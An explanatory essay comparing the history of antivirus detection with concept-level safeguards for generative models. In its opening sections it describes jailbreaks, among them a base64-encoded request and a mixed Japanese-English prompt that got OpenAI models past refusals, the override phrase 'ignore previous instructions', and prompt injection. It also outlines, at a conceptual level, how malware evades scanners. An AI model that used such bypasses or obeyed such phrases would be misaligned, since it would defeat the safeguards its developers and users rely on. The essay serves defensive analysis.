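# What the Antivirus Arms Race Predicts About Concept-Level Defenses for Generative Models

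## What is the blocklist problem, and why compare malware with generated content?

A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, and anything not on it is allowed. For example, a mobile phone's list of blocked numbers stops calls from those numbers and lets all others through. Antivirus software began as a blocklist of known harmful programs, and some filters on AI chatbots and image generators are blocklists of words. The blocklist problem is that such a list misses forbidden items in unfamiliar forms and harmful items that nobody thought to list.

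Some newer AI safeguards look for a forbidden meaning inside the model, whatever words the user chose. Antivirus companies made a similar change decades ago, when they began to detect harmful programs by their general traits and behavior, not only by exact matches. The record of what happened next gives some basis for guessing what will happen to the AI safeguards.

### Malware, scanners and signatures

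Malware is software written to damage a computer, disrupt it or get into it without permission. Ransomware, the kind most people have heard of, encrypts the photographs and documents on a machine, and the attacker asks for money to unlock them. A scanner is a program that checks files for malware. For instance, it might check an email attachment when someone clicks on it.

Classic antivirus scanners recognize known malware by its signature, which is a byte pattern or other fixed fingerprint. To create a signature, an antivirus company has to obtain a sample of the malware, confirm that it is malicious, and extract a pattern from it. Customers' scanners can flag files containing that pattern only after the company sends it to them. Malware authors responded with polymorphic malware, among other things. Its code looks different in each copy but does the same thing, so a signature taken from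 one copy may not match another.

### Generative models, representations and concepts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines generative AI as AI that creates new content, such as text, images or audio, by learning patterns from existing data. For example, a chatbot can write a birthday poem in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers add safeguards to keep the model from causing harm. Many of these come from fine-tuning, which is extra training in which the model learns from examples to refuse certain requests.

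Current generative models are neural networks, which turn words into numbers and pass those numbers through a series of layers. A representation is the list of numbers a neural network uses to encode an input or a partly written answer. A language model's representations of "sofa" and "couch" are similar, even though the words are spelled differently, because people use them in similar sentences.

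A concept here is a meaning that a model represents in a recognizable way across different wordings. For example, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active in English, French and Chinese. These features triggered a concept of largeness, and Claude answered in the language of the question.

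Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) contains a short recipe. Feed the model a word or phrase w, such as "Jupiter" or "San Francisco", record the activations (the numbers the network computes) at one layer, and subtract a baseline b so that what the word itself contributes stands out:

rep(w) = activation(w) − b

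The result is a direction, and a developer can measure how far the activations for new text point the same way. Other researchers represent a concept with more than one direction. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) deals with concepts that come with a set of labels, such as gender or profession, and searches for a subspace, which is a smaller space inside the full one that several directions together span. It also lists competing definitions. A developer therefore can't simply look up "the concept of violence" in a model, and has to choose a definition, supply the words or examples, and estimate the direction from them.

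A concept-level defense is a safeguard that detects or suppresses a meaning in a model's representations, however that meaning is worded. Its main target is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) give a mild example in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign, and the model declined to answer. When they sent the same question in base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, the model didn't refuse. Its reply began with "definitely", but the rest was close to nonsense, which they attributed to the model's size.

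### Variation and coverage

Suppose a school runs a message board and bans the word "murder". A pupil who writes "homicide" gets through. This is the problem of variation, where one forbidden thing can take many forms. Another pupil asks how to set fire to the gym, and that message also gets through because the school never listed arson in any form. Harmful things missing from the list are a problem of coverage.

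The two weaknesses need different fixes. To handle variation, the school needs a better recognizer, one that treats "homicide", "bump off" and "m-u-r-d-e-r" alike. Better coverage requires a longer list, and someone has to think of adding arson in advance. Progress on one may not help with the other. A recognizer that caught every mention of murder, whatever the synonym, spelling or language, would still pass every message about arson, so listing concepts instead of words doesn't solve the coverage problem.

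Variation is an especially severe problem in natural language. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes under that name, advises caution with lists of known bad content because an attacker can rephrase in infinitely many ways. Its example is a filter for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", which attackers use to override what a developer has told a model to do.

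The best-known complaint about the coverage of blocklists is much older, and its main example is antivirus. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the security engineer Marcus Ranum called the habit of listing known threats "Enumerating Badness". He wrote that a typical antivirus package of the time knew more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine, and that industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. He argued that it made more sense to list the 30 programs and let nothing else run, and he saw the need for regular signature updates as a symptom of the mistake. On one banking project, he persuaded the client to accept only web requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and he reported that the site held up well.

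Ranum's cure works only if someone can list everything good. A bank can do that for its web addresses. Ranum expected managers to object that they could not do it for a large company's software, and he had little patience with them. The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose chatbot, because people value it for answering questions that nobody foresaw. An assistant that handles only train bookings might manage with a list of permitted topics. The makers of general models mostly have to describe what is bad, so they face the same coverage problem.

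### Counting misses and false alarms

The school's filter also makes the opposite mistake. It blocks the book club's thread on murder mysteries. Any measure of a filter has to count both kinds of error, and four numbers are enough. Here are invented counts for 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful message** | 80 | 20 |
| **Harmless message** | 45 | 855 |

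The evasion rate is the share of harmful items or attempts that a defense misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a defense flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Neither of the other two rates depends on it, but the number of false alarms that reviewers must handle depends on it heavily.

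Either rate is easy to bring to zero on its own. A filter that flags every message has an evasion rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100 percent, and a filter that flags nothing has the reverse. Most real detectors give each item a score, and the operator picks the score at which flagging starts. If the school lowers that threshold, the filter might catch 95 of the 100 harmful messages but also flag 270 of the 900 harmless ones, six times as many as before. The evasion rate would fall from 20 to 5 percent without any improvement in the detector itself.

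The standard remedy is to look at all the settings together on a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate (100 percent minus the evasion rate) against the false positive rate. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes the term in its glossary of attacks on machine learning. A fair comparison of two detectors requires both curves, or at least evasion rates measured at the same false positive rate.

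Another limit of the table is that its set of harmful messages is fixed. An adaptive attacker studies a defense and adjusts to it, like the pupil who sees "murder" vanish and types "homicide". If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Real attempts are not independent. The attacker learns something from each refusal, which raises the figure, while a good filter may stop all ten attempts for the same reason, which lowers it. Repeated failures can also expose the attacker, and David C recommends that operators log and respond to them. The meaning of any published evasion rate therefore depends heavily on whether the harmful items came from a fixed collection or from people who could see the result and try again.

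### The comparison with cybersecurity

Williams-King and colleagues use the stop-sign example in a position paper, where they argue that safety fine-tuning has become a cat-and-mouse game familiar to security engineers. Developers mostly react, patching each method an attacker finds while similar ones stay open. In one of their tests, GPT-4o refused a question about breaking into a car in both English and Japanese. When the Japanese version ended with a request to reply in English, the model listed tools. These included hammers and crowbars because the translation asked about breaking a car rather than breaking into one. The researchers suspect that the safety training included examples in each language but none that combined the two.

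Their explanation is mainly that jailbreaks take less work than defenses. A new jailbreak is a few lines of text, and bloggers keep lists of working ones, whereas a new defense takes research and retraining. One phrase, "Ignore all previous instructions", overrode developers' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defenses, meaning safety designed in from the start and, where possible, backed by mathematical guarantees.

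This is thin evidence. It consists of six parallels with computer security and a handful of prompts to models from 2024, and nobody counted how many similar attacks survived any given patch. The abstract says only that many "might remain". Antivirus scanning is not among the six parallels, which draw on topics such as memory corruption, previously unknown exploits and internet routing.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a later theoretical paper, shows how much difference the claim would make if it were true. It contrasts patches that stop one attack with patches that close a whole family of attacks sharing a mechanism. Suppose there are 1,000 working attacks in 10 families of 100, and the defender encounters one of the 1,000 at random each round, whether or not it has already been patched. If each patch stops only one attack, the average wait for the next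 useful discovery is 1,000/k rounds when k attacks are still open. Adding up the waits from k = 1,000 down to 1 gives about 7,500 rounds to close everything. If each patch closes a whole family, the average wait is 10/j rounds when j families are still open, and the total is about 29 rounds. A concept-level defense is in effect a bet on the second kind of patch. Both totals assume a finite number of attacks, and the second also assumes that the attacks come in families that a single patch can close. Whether jailbreaks fit these assumptions is an empirical question.

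Other papers have drawn on the same history with more modest aims. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) mentions consumer antivirus programs among systems that evolved alongside their threats, and recommends layered defenses, continual updates and plans for when a defense fails. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) starts from the security adage that no system is completely foolproof, and treats repeated rounds of attack and repair as a way to make attacks more expensive.

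This comparison is an argument by analogy, and security analogies can mislead even the people who know security best. David C gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Engineers learned to prevent it by having the database keep commands and data separate. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, looks like the same flaw, so an experienced engineer may expect a similar fix. But a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data, and he thinks a complete fix may never come. Williams-King and colleagues also recognize this lack of separation, but they liken prompt injection to memory corruption and include strict separation of code and data among the solutions that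 engineers might carry over. The two accounts differ on whether the old remedy will transfer, and analogy alone cannot settle that question.

The antivirus analogy needs the same suspicion. Testing it means comparing measurements from the two fields: evasion rates at known false positive rates, the time defenders take to update, and the harm false alarms do to the people affected. The comparison should address whether detecting concepts removes the problem of variation, the problem of coverage, both or neither, and what the tradeoffs are.

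## Why did antivirus signatures stop being enough?

Early viruses copied themselves byte for byte, so a scanner could find every copy by searching for one short pattern. During the 1990s, virus authors learned to change more and more of the code between copies. Antivirus companies searched for whatever stayed the same, until some viruses had almost no fixed bytes left.

### Searching files for known bytes

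A computer virus is malware that spreads by inserting itself into other programs. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes the first scanners as "glorified string-searching programs". To create a signature for a virus, an analyst looked for a sequence of machine instructions that appeared in every infected file and was unique to that virus. The scanner searched every program on a customer's machine and reported an infection if it found any of the company's signatures.

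*Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2003) includes a 24-byte signature for Chernobyl, a virus that peaked in 1998 and overwrites the victim's hard disk. The same bytes occur in versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which differ mainly in the date the damage starts. Even an ordinary signature can therefore catch a small family of viruses, as long as the virus author doesn't change those bytes.

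The lists were short enough for this to work. In March 1993 Microsoft released version 6.0 of MS-DOS, its operating system for personal computers, with a scanner that could recognize 1,234 viruses. Its definitions took up 60 kilobytes, or about 50 bytes per virus. The scanner couldn't update itself, so users had to download new definitions from an electronic bulletin board and install them by hand. By the last update, in June 1996, the list had nearly doubled to 2,371 viruses. Nachenberg put the number of DOS viruses at more than 10,000 by that November, so the list covered only about a quarter of them. That fraction is rough because one definition can cover several variants.

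Scanning was also slow, because searching whole programs for hundreds of signatures took a long time on the computers of the time. Most viruses were smaller than four kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the program they infected, so companies had their scanners read less than eight kilobytes of each file. This made scanning much faster, but it relied on virus authors continuing to put their code in those places.

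### What each disguise left unchanged

The first virus to protect itself with encryption appeared in 1988. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambles the body when someone runs the infected program. Most of these viruses use a new key for each copy, which changes the bytes of the body. In Nachenberg's toy example, the key is the number of places each letter moves along the alphabet, so "VIRUS" becomes "WJSVT" with a key of 1 and "XKTWU" with a key of 2.

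The decryptor has to stay unencrypted because the processor runs it first. It was identical in every copy, so analysts took their signatures from it. Most decryptors had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was usually enough, but shorter patterns are more likely to appear in harmless programs. To confirm a match, the scanner tried some simple decryption methods on the rest of the file and looked for the known virus.

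Virus authors then began to vary the decryptor. Oligomorphic code builds it from a small stock of interchangeable pieces. Whale, the first known example, appeared in 1990 and had a few dozen decryptors. Memorial, a later virus for Windows 95, had 96 decryptor patterns, according to the virus researcher Peter Szor, cited in University of Virginia course slides (2021). The slides show two of Memorial's decryptors, which do the same job but have some instructions in a different order and use a different instruction to close the loop.

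Suppose a decryptor has n pieces, and its author has written k interchangeable versions of each. The decryptor can then take kⁿ forms, so five pieces with three versions each give 3⁵ = 243. Because every form draws on the same stock of pieces, an antivirus company could write one signature for each version of each piece, or 3 × 5 = 15, and have the scanner look for a chain of five in the right order, instead of writing one for each of the 243 forms.

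If a virus has 20 pieces and each piece has ten versions, the virus can take 10²⁰ forms. A list with one 16-byte signature per form would fill 1.6 billion terabytes, while a list of every version of each piece would have 200 entries. But short pieces also occur in clean programs, and the chain of pieces becomes hard to follow if the virus writer shuffles their order or mixes in instructions that do nothing useful.

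Polymorphic viruses took so many forms that nobody could list them all. Mark Washburn wrote the first one, known as 1260, in 1990, and it randomized its decryptor. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) dates the first widespread polymorphic infections to 1991. In 1992 a virus author who called himself Dark Avenger gave others his Mutation Engine, with instructions, so they could build it into their own viruses. A mutation engine writes a new decryptor for each copy of a virus. According to Nachenberg, some of the more complex engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of decryptors.

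The virus body under the encryption was still the same in every copy, and it had to be decrypted in memory before it could run. So antivirus companies ran suspect programs in a simulated computer and searched its memory for an ordinary signature.

Metamorphic viruses, which appeared in the late 1990s, have no constant body to find because they rewrite their code for each copy, replacing instructions with equivalent ones and moving them around. The Rutgers University course notes *Defenses Against Malware* compare the engines that do this to compilers, which turn source code into machine code. Some metamorphic viruses also insert their code into the middle of the host program, which defeats scanners that look only in the usual places. Each copy still does the same thing when it runs, but a byte pattern is a poor way to describe behavior.

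An integrity checker records what the clean files on a machine look like and reports any change, so it needs no list of viruses and avoids the problem of disguises. This resembles Marcus Ranum's proposal to list the good programs, and Microsoft's 1993 package included a simple version. Symantec's *Hunting for Metamorphic* notes that neither integrity checking nor behavior blocking became as popular as the scanner.

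### The price of one more form

A mutation engine is hard to write, because every random decryptor it produces has to work. Nachenberg says most engines are far more complex than the viruses they accompany. But the author only has to write the engine once, and other people can reuse it with very little effort. Each new form then takes only a moment of computing time on the victim's machine.

Defenders had to do much more work. Symantec wrote in 1996 that companies often spent days or months on the detection routine for a single polymorphic virus. It had a reason to stress the burden, since it was promoting a product that promised to reduce it, but the imbalance doesn't depend on the exact figure. If each signature catches only one form, the defender can't keep up even at a minute per signature. When a signature catches something that all the forms share, the defender also does the work only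 once, however many forms there are. The attacker then has to remove the shared part, which may be hard.

Most virus authors in the mid-1990s didn't write polymorphic viruses, which made up about 5 percent of the more than 8,000 viruses known in 1996. Symantec counted only 20 polymorphic viruses in circulation, up from 16 a year earlier, but two of them, One Half and Natas, were among the 20 most common viruses of any kind.

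### Patterns with gaps

The generic signature was the first attempt to match a family of files instead of a single file. It keeps the bytes that the family shares and leaves gaps, called wildcards, where members differ. For example, a virus writer can break up a fixed pattern by adding instructions that tell the processor to do nothing, which doesn't change what the virus does. Christodorescu and Jha show the signature for the Chernobyl virus rewritten to allow any number of these between the real instructions. They report that by 2003 most antivirus programs used such flexible patterns.

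A wildcard handles only the variation that an analyst expected. A looser pattern catches more variants but also matches more clean programs. Nachenberg describes the same problem with an earlier method, in which analysts wrote a separate detection program for each mutation engine's typical output. Complex engines produced decryptors so varied that they were often hard to tell from legitimate code.

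### Testing the scanners against altered malware

Christodorescu and Jha tested three commercial scanners on four known viruses, and each scanner recognized all four. The researchers then inserted do-nothing instructions into the viruses and changed the order of the code in the file, and the scanners recognized none of them. The do-nothing instructions alone were enough to make Norton AntiVirus miss Chernobyl. The researchers' own prototype, which compared the structure of programs instead of their bytes, still caught all four altered viruses. However, they had designed it to withstand these particular changes, so its success is little evidence that it would withstand others.

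A second study gives a better idea of why signatures failed. Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, took eight viruses written in Visual Basic, a programming language, and generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each. They also worked out which lines of a virus each scanner was matching, using only the scanner's verdicts on altered copies. An attacker with a copy of the scanner could do the same. For four of the viruses, they compared the size of the signature with the share of variants that the scanner missed:

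| Scanner (signature size / variants missed) | Anna Kournikova | Melissa | Lucky2 | Yovp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Norton** | 3% / 12% | 100% / 87% | 6% / 85% | 7% / 56% |
| **Sophos** | 41% / 12% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| **McAfee** | 100% / 75% | 23% / 5% | 22% / 53% | 20% / 38% |

The five signatures that covered a virus's whole text missed 92 percent of variants on average, while the seven that covered only part of it missed 37 percent. But Norton's signature for Lucky2 missed 85 percent of variants even though it covered only 6 percent of the text, presumably because the alterations often hit those few lines.

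The researchers tested only malware, so they could not measure how many false alarms the shorter signatures would cause. But they triggered one by accident when they typed the signatures into a table in their paper and saved the document. The antivirus program on one author's computer flagged that part of the paper as infected and quarantined it, because it contained the signature bytes and the scanner could not distinguish an article about viruses from an infected file.

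Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) tested stronger alterations in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*. Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Their tool replaced fixed numbers in a program, such as the address of the next instruction, with calculations that always give the same result but are hard to work out without running them. They applied it to three worms (malware that spreads across networks) and tested four commercial scanners. Eight of the 12 original detections disappeared. The other four remained because two of the scanners also matched bytes in the part of the file that holds data, which the tool had not changed. Changing those bytes removed the remaining detections too.

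Another detector, built for research, looked for meaning instead of bytes. It searched for any program that gets its own file name from Windows and then copies that file somewhere else, as these worms do. It caught all three originals and none of the altered versions. The altered worms still fitted that description, but the detector could no longer tell from their code which Windows functions they were calling. Concept-level defenses face a similar risk, since even a well-chosen concept is of little use if an attacker can disturb the representation in which the defense looks for it.

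The alterations had few drawbacks for an attacker. In a test on 774 ordinary Linux programs, 11 crashed after the tool had rewritten them, and most of the others seemed to work normally. The code more than tripled in size on average, and demanding programs ran about 50 percent slower, but this matters little to an attacker using someone else's computer. Moser and colleagues had not seen these techniques in real malware at the time. They considered flagging any program that seemed to be disguised, but legitimate companies also disguise their code to protect it from copying. They recommended watching programs as they run instead.

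Also in 2007, Song, Locasto and colleagues, in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, asked how many signatures a complete list would need. Shellcode is a small piece of machine code that an attacker injects into a running program through a flaw. The researchers generated 10,000 decryptors with each of six engines and scored each engine on how much its decryptors varied, with random bytes scoring 1.00. ADMmutate scored highest at 0.91, and the lowest score was 0.07. CLET, which scored 0.63, left the same nine-byte string in every decryptor, so one signature would have caught them all. The strings left behind differed from engine to engine, and the researchers expected later versions of CLET to remove its string.

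They then ran an automated search for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code, as a decryptor does. After several weeks, the search had found about two million and showed no sign of slowing down. They concluded that such code fills the whole space of possible byte strings, and that covering 30-byte decryptors could take on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures.

This goes further than the evidence. There are 2⁸⁰ possible ten-byte strings, so two million is fewer than two in every billion billion, and the sequences did not have to be complete, working decryptors. The figure of 2²⁴⁰ is the number of all possible 30-byte strings, most of which would decrypt nothing. The search does show that workable sequences are plentiful and share no obvious pattern, which makes them hard to list. Song and colleagues reach a position close to Ranum's and suggest describing normal traffic instead.

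### Half a million files a day

The testing institute AV-TEST registers over 450,000 new malicious and potentially unwanted programs a day, according to its *Malware* page. At that rate, in about four minutes it registers as many programs as Microsoft's whole list contained in 1993.

That comparison exaggerates the growth because the two numbers count different things. Microsoft's list counted viruses, and one entry could cover any number of identical copies. If an engine gives every copy different bytes, each copy can count as a new program even if it uses no new technique. A decryptor with five pieces and 14 versions of each has 14⁵ = 537,824 forms, so one such engine could produce more than a day's total. That total also includes unwanted programs that are not malware. AV-TEST adds that many samples are active only briefly and few pose a lasting threat.

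Counts of attacks are far smaller. In all of 2025, AV-TEST recorded 1,119 ransomware attacks in Europe and neighboring regions, though it warns that its monitoring may not catch everything. The two figures cover different areas and kinds of malware, so their ratio means little, and neither measures how many new techniques attackers invented.

Signatures are still useful against files that someone has already analyzed. Rutgers University describes them as fast and reliable, with few false alarms, and a match also identifies the malware. Modern products use them to block files known to be malicious, and analyze further any file not known to be either malicious or safe.

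## Did heuristics, behavior monitoring and machine learning solve it?

Antivirus companies have three main ways to judge a file that matches no signature. Heuristic detection flags a file that has general traits of malware. Behavioral detection flags a program by what it does when it runs. A learned classifier is trained on labeled examples to distinguish malware from clean software. Together with frequent updates, these methods let the best products stop more than 99 percent of common malware. Many detectors do much worse when the updates stop or when an attacker studies them.

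### What each method can recognize

A static heuristic examines a file without running it. Suppose a scanner gives a program three points if it contains instructions for copying itself into other programs, two if it changes which programs start with Windows, and two if part of it is encrypted. The scanner flags anything with five points or more. It will flag any virus with the first two traits, whatever its exact bytes and even if no analyst has seen it before. The virus's author can remove or hide one of these traits, as Moser and colleagues did when they concealed which Windows functions a worm was calling. Clean programs have some of these traits too. An installer that changes the startup list and encrypts part of its code to prevent copying gets four points, so the scanner will flag it if the antivirus company lowers the threshold to four.

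An emulator, the simulated computer that made polymorphic viruses decrypt themselves, can also watch for virus-like actions, such as overwriting other programs. It can therefore recognize viruses that do the same things even if they share no code. Attackers respond by writing malware that checks for signs of a simulation and does nothing harmful when it finds them. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 40 to 80 percent of malware evades sandboxes, the controlled environments in which analysts run suspicious programs.

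A behavior monitor watches programs on the customer's own machine, where malware that stays inactive does no harm. But it can act only once the program is running. A monitor that recognizes ransomware because it encrypts one file after another has to let it encrypt a few first, although some products can undo the changes. Attackers can also slow the malware down or divide the work among several programs. Behavior varies even without such tricks. Kaya and colleagues note that recordings of the same malware on two machines often have little in common.

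To build a learned classifier, a company collects files known to be malicious or clean and turns each one into a list of numbers, called features. These might record the file's size, the text in it and the functions it calls. Training produces a rule that gives malicious files high scores and clean files low ones. The rule can use combinations of traits that no analyst would have thought of. It relies on whatever traits the malicious training files share and the clean ones lack, including incidental ones that come from how the files were collected. An attacker who finds an incidental trait can change it without altering the harmful part of the malware.

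Antivirus products run these methods in sequence. In the version Kaya and colleagues describe, blocklists and signatures come first, then static classifiers, then behavioral detection. Each stage receives only the files that earlier stages could not classify.

### Scanners without updates

In a frozen test, testers stop updating a detector and then try it on malware that appeared later. The Austrian testing institute AV-Comparatives ran such tests on commercial products that were cut off from their makers' cloud services. It scanned each new sample, then ran any the scan missed to see whether the product would block them based on their behavior.

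For AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), the testers froze 13 products on 7 March and collected 1,200 new samples. For AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), they froze 12 products on 3 March and collected 1,463. The false alarms in this table are clean files that each product flagged in a separate test in the same month:

| Product | 2014 protection | 2014 false alarms | 2015 protection | 2015 false alarms |
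|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 98% | 3 | 99% | 9 |
| Kaspersky | 97% | 9 | 92% | 9 |
| ESET | 90% | 1 | 86% | 1 |
| F-Secure | 88% | 5 | 93% | 19 |
| eScan | 85% | 4 | 93% | 19 |
| Emsisoft | 85% | 3 | 76% | 16 |
| BullGuard | 84% | 3 | 90% | 19 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0–1 | 53% | 0–1 |
| Tencent | 75% | 3 | – | – |
| AVG | 74% | 9 | – | – |
| Lavasoft | 73% | 3 | 53% | 19 |
| Fortinet | 66% | 2 | 51% | 6 |
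| AhnLab | 57% | 16 | – | – |
| Avast | – | – | 67% | 77 |
| ThreatTrack | – | – | 47% | 50 |

A scanner that recognized only exact copies of known files would have stopped none of these samples. The median product stopped 84 percent in 2014 and 81 percent in 2015, so general detection was a large improvement over exact matching.

But the products differed widely. Microsoft's evasion rate rose from 25 to 47 percent, while Bitdefender's stayed at 2 percent or less. The samples were different each year, so Microsoft's increase may partly reflect which malware was in circulation. The differences between products were more than luck, though, because Microsoft, Lavasoft and Fortinet were the bottom three in both years among the ten products tested both times.

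Some of the percentages also assume that users make the right choice half the time. AV-Comparatives gave a product half credit when it asked the user whether to let a program run. In 2014 eScan blocked 851 samples outright, asked about 348 and missed one. Its score of 85 percent would be 71 percent if users had allowed all 348 and 99.9 percent if they had blocked them all.

An earlier test, AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012*, scored heuristics alone and heuristics with behavioral protection for the 11 products whose makers asked for both. Adding behavioral protection raised PC Tools from 53 to 82 percent and Bitdefender from 82 to 97, but four products gained nothing. Some behavior blockers warned about one component of the malware while other parts kept running, and the testers counted these cases as failures. They recommended behavior blockers as a complement to scanning,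 because the malware is already running by the time a blocker acts.

### More protection or fewer false alarms

In 2015 ESET stopped 86 percent of the samples with one false alarm, while Avast stopped 67 percent with 77, so a product that raises more false alarms does not necessarily catch more malware. Moving a detector's threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but a better detector can reduce both.

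Among the top scorers in the 2012 test, a slightly higher score seems to have come with many more false alarms. Qihoo had the best heuristic score, 95 percent, but raised 149 false alarms. Kaspersky and G Data both scored 90 percent, with 9 and 13 false alarms respectively.

Among products tested in both years, more false alarms did not always come with better protection. The four products whose protection improved from 2014 to 2015 all had at least three times as many false alarms, which is what looser matching would produce. But Emsisoft, Lavasoft and Fortinet also had more false alarms in 2015, and their protection fell. F-Secure, eScan, BullGuard and Lavasoft each had exactly 19 false alarms, which suggests that they shared a detection engine, as is common in the industry. If they did, their rows in the table are not independent results.

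Converting the false-alarm counts to false positive rates would require the number of clean files in the test. The counts are also weak evidence about behavior blockers, which AV-Comparatives checked on only 200 popular software packages in 2014 and 100 in 2015, finding no additional false alarms. Zero false alarms in 100 packages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and popular programs are the ones antivirus companies are most likely to have checked already.

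The protection rates also have limits. Entry was optional, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. AhnLab, which came last in 2014, was absent in 2015. The samples were widespread malware, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the products would stop an attack written for a single victim. The samples also appeared shortly after the freeze, so the tests measured only the first days without updates. In 2012 the testers narrowed the collection period to about a day, which they gave as one reason scores were higher than in earlier years.

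Antivirus makers complained mainly about the missing cloud connection. AV-Comparatives called this a marketing excuse, because cloud services mostly listed malware already known, and some cloud-dependent products took weeks to detect every sample. The objection is still partly valid, because most home users have a connection and their products use it.

### Learned classifiers outside the laboratory

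Published malware classifiers often have excellent scores. Kaya and colleagues tested three that detect about 95 percent of malware in sandbox recordings at a false positive rate of 1 percent. They used about a million recordings of 26,000 programs running on customers' computers. An antivirus company had made these recordings, and all the malware in them had got past its defenses. At the same false positive rate, classifiers trained on sandbox recordings detected about 17 percent of this malware, and those trained on recordings from customers' computers detected about 49 percent.

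Part of the drop occurs because behavioral detection comes last in the chain and gets only the hard cases. When the researchers adjusted the sandbox test for this alone, detection fell from 95 to about 60 percent. Most of the rest comes from differences between a sandbox and a real computer. For example, malware that detects a sandbox often stops early and leaves a short recording, so the classifiers learned to treat short recordings as a sign of malware. That shortcut works in the laboratory but not on a customer's computer. Better training methods raised the two results only to about 22 and 52 percent.

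These figures show that a detector's score in isolation can greatly overstate what it adds behind other defenses, and AI safeguards also come in layers. The antivirus product as a whole can still stop far more than half of all malware. If the earlier stages stop 95 of 100 malicious programs and the last stage catches 49 percent of the other five, the product stops more than 97.

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced a different weakness in a commercial product, Cylance's antivirus, which used a neural network. One simple, general change made it mistake known malware for clean files, and the attacker did not have to rewrite the malware. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the change reportedly worked on about 85 percent of the malicious files tested, while Cylance found 50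 percent in its own tests.

Changing the bytes in one virus gets it past one signature. The change that got past Cylance worked on several unrelated families of malware because the product judged them all with the same model. One weakness in a general detector can therefore let through many kinds of malware. Within three days, Cylance released a patch that removed the most easily manipulated features. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering, and advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

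### How classifiers age

A classifier gets worse as malware and clean software change, even if no attacker studies it. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. It compared a common laboratory test with a two-year test of a classifier without retraining.

The laboratory test, ten-fold cross-validation, mixed apps from all three years and divided them into ten parts. The researchers trained each classifier on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. The training data therefore included close relatives of much of the malware in the test, and some apps newer than the ones being classified. In the frozen test, the researchers trained the classifiers only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

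The researchers scored both tests with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier DREBIN scored 0.91 in cross-validation but averaged 0.58 over the 24 months of the frozen test. Another classifier, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. DREBIN's average recall in the frozen test was only 0.48, so it missed about half of the malware.

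A deep-learning classifier with the same input features as DREBIN did better in the frozen test, averaging 0.64, though it still lost a good deal of its accuracy. Pendlebury and colleagues suspect that its learned representation was less tied to details of the 2014 apps, but they don't claim that deep learning always ages better. The result is mildly encouraging for concept-level defenses, which also depend on learned representations.

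The same study shows the tradeoff within individual detectors. When the researchers raised the share of malware in DREBIN's training data from 10 to 50 percent, its misses over the two years fell from 3,851 to 1,793, but its false alarms rose from 965 to 3,728. The same change cut MaMaDroid's misses from 5,689 to 2,689 and raised its false alarms from 274 to 4,160.

Monthly retraining on every new app helped more, raising DREBIN's average from 0.58 to 0.82, but somebody would have had to label 71,988 apps. Labeling only the 1 percent that the classifier was least sure about, or 709 apps, raised it to 0.71, more than half of the gain. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. At that rate, labeling the smaller set would take about nine days instead of 900. Even with full retraining, DREBIN did not return to 0.91, and an extended version of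 the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), repeats the warning that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

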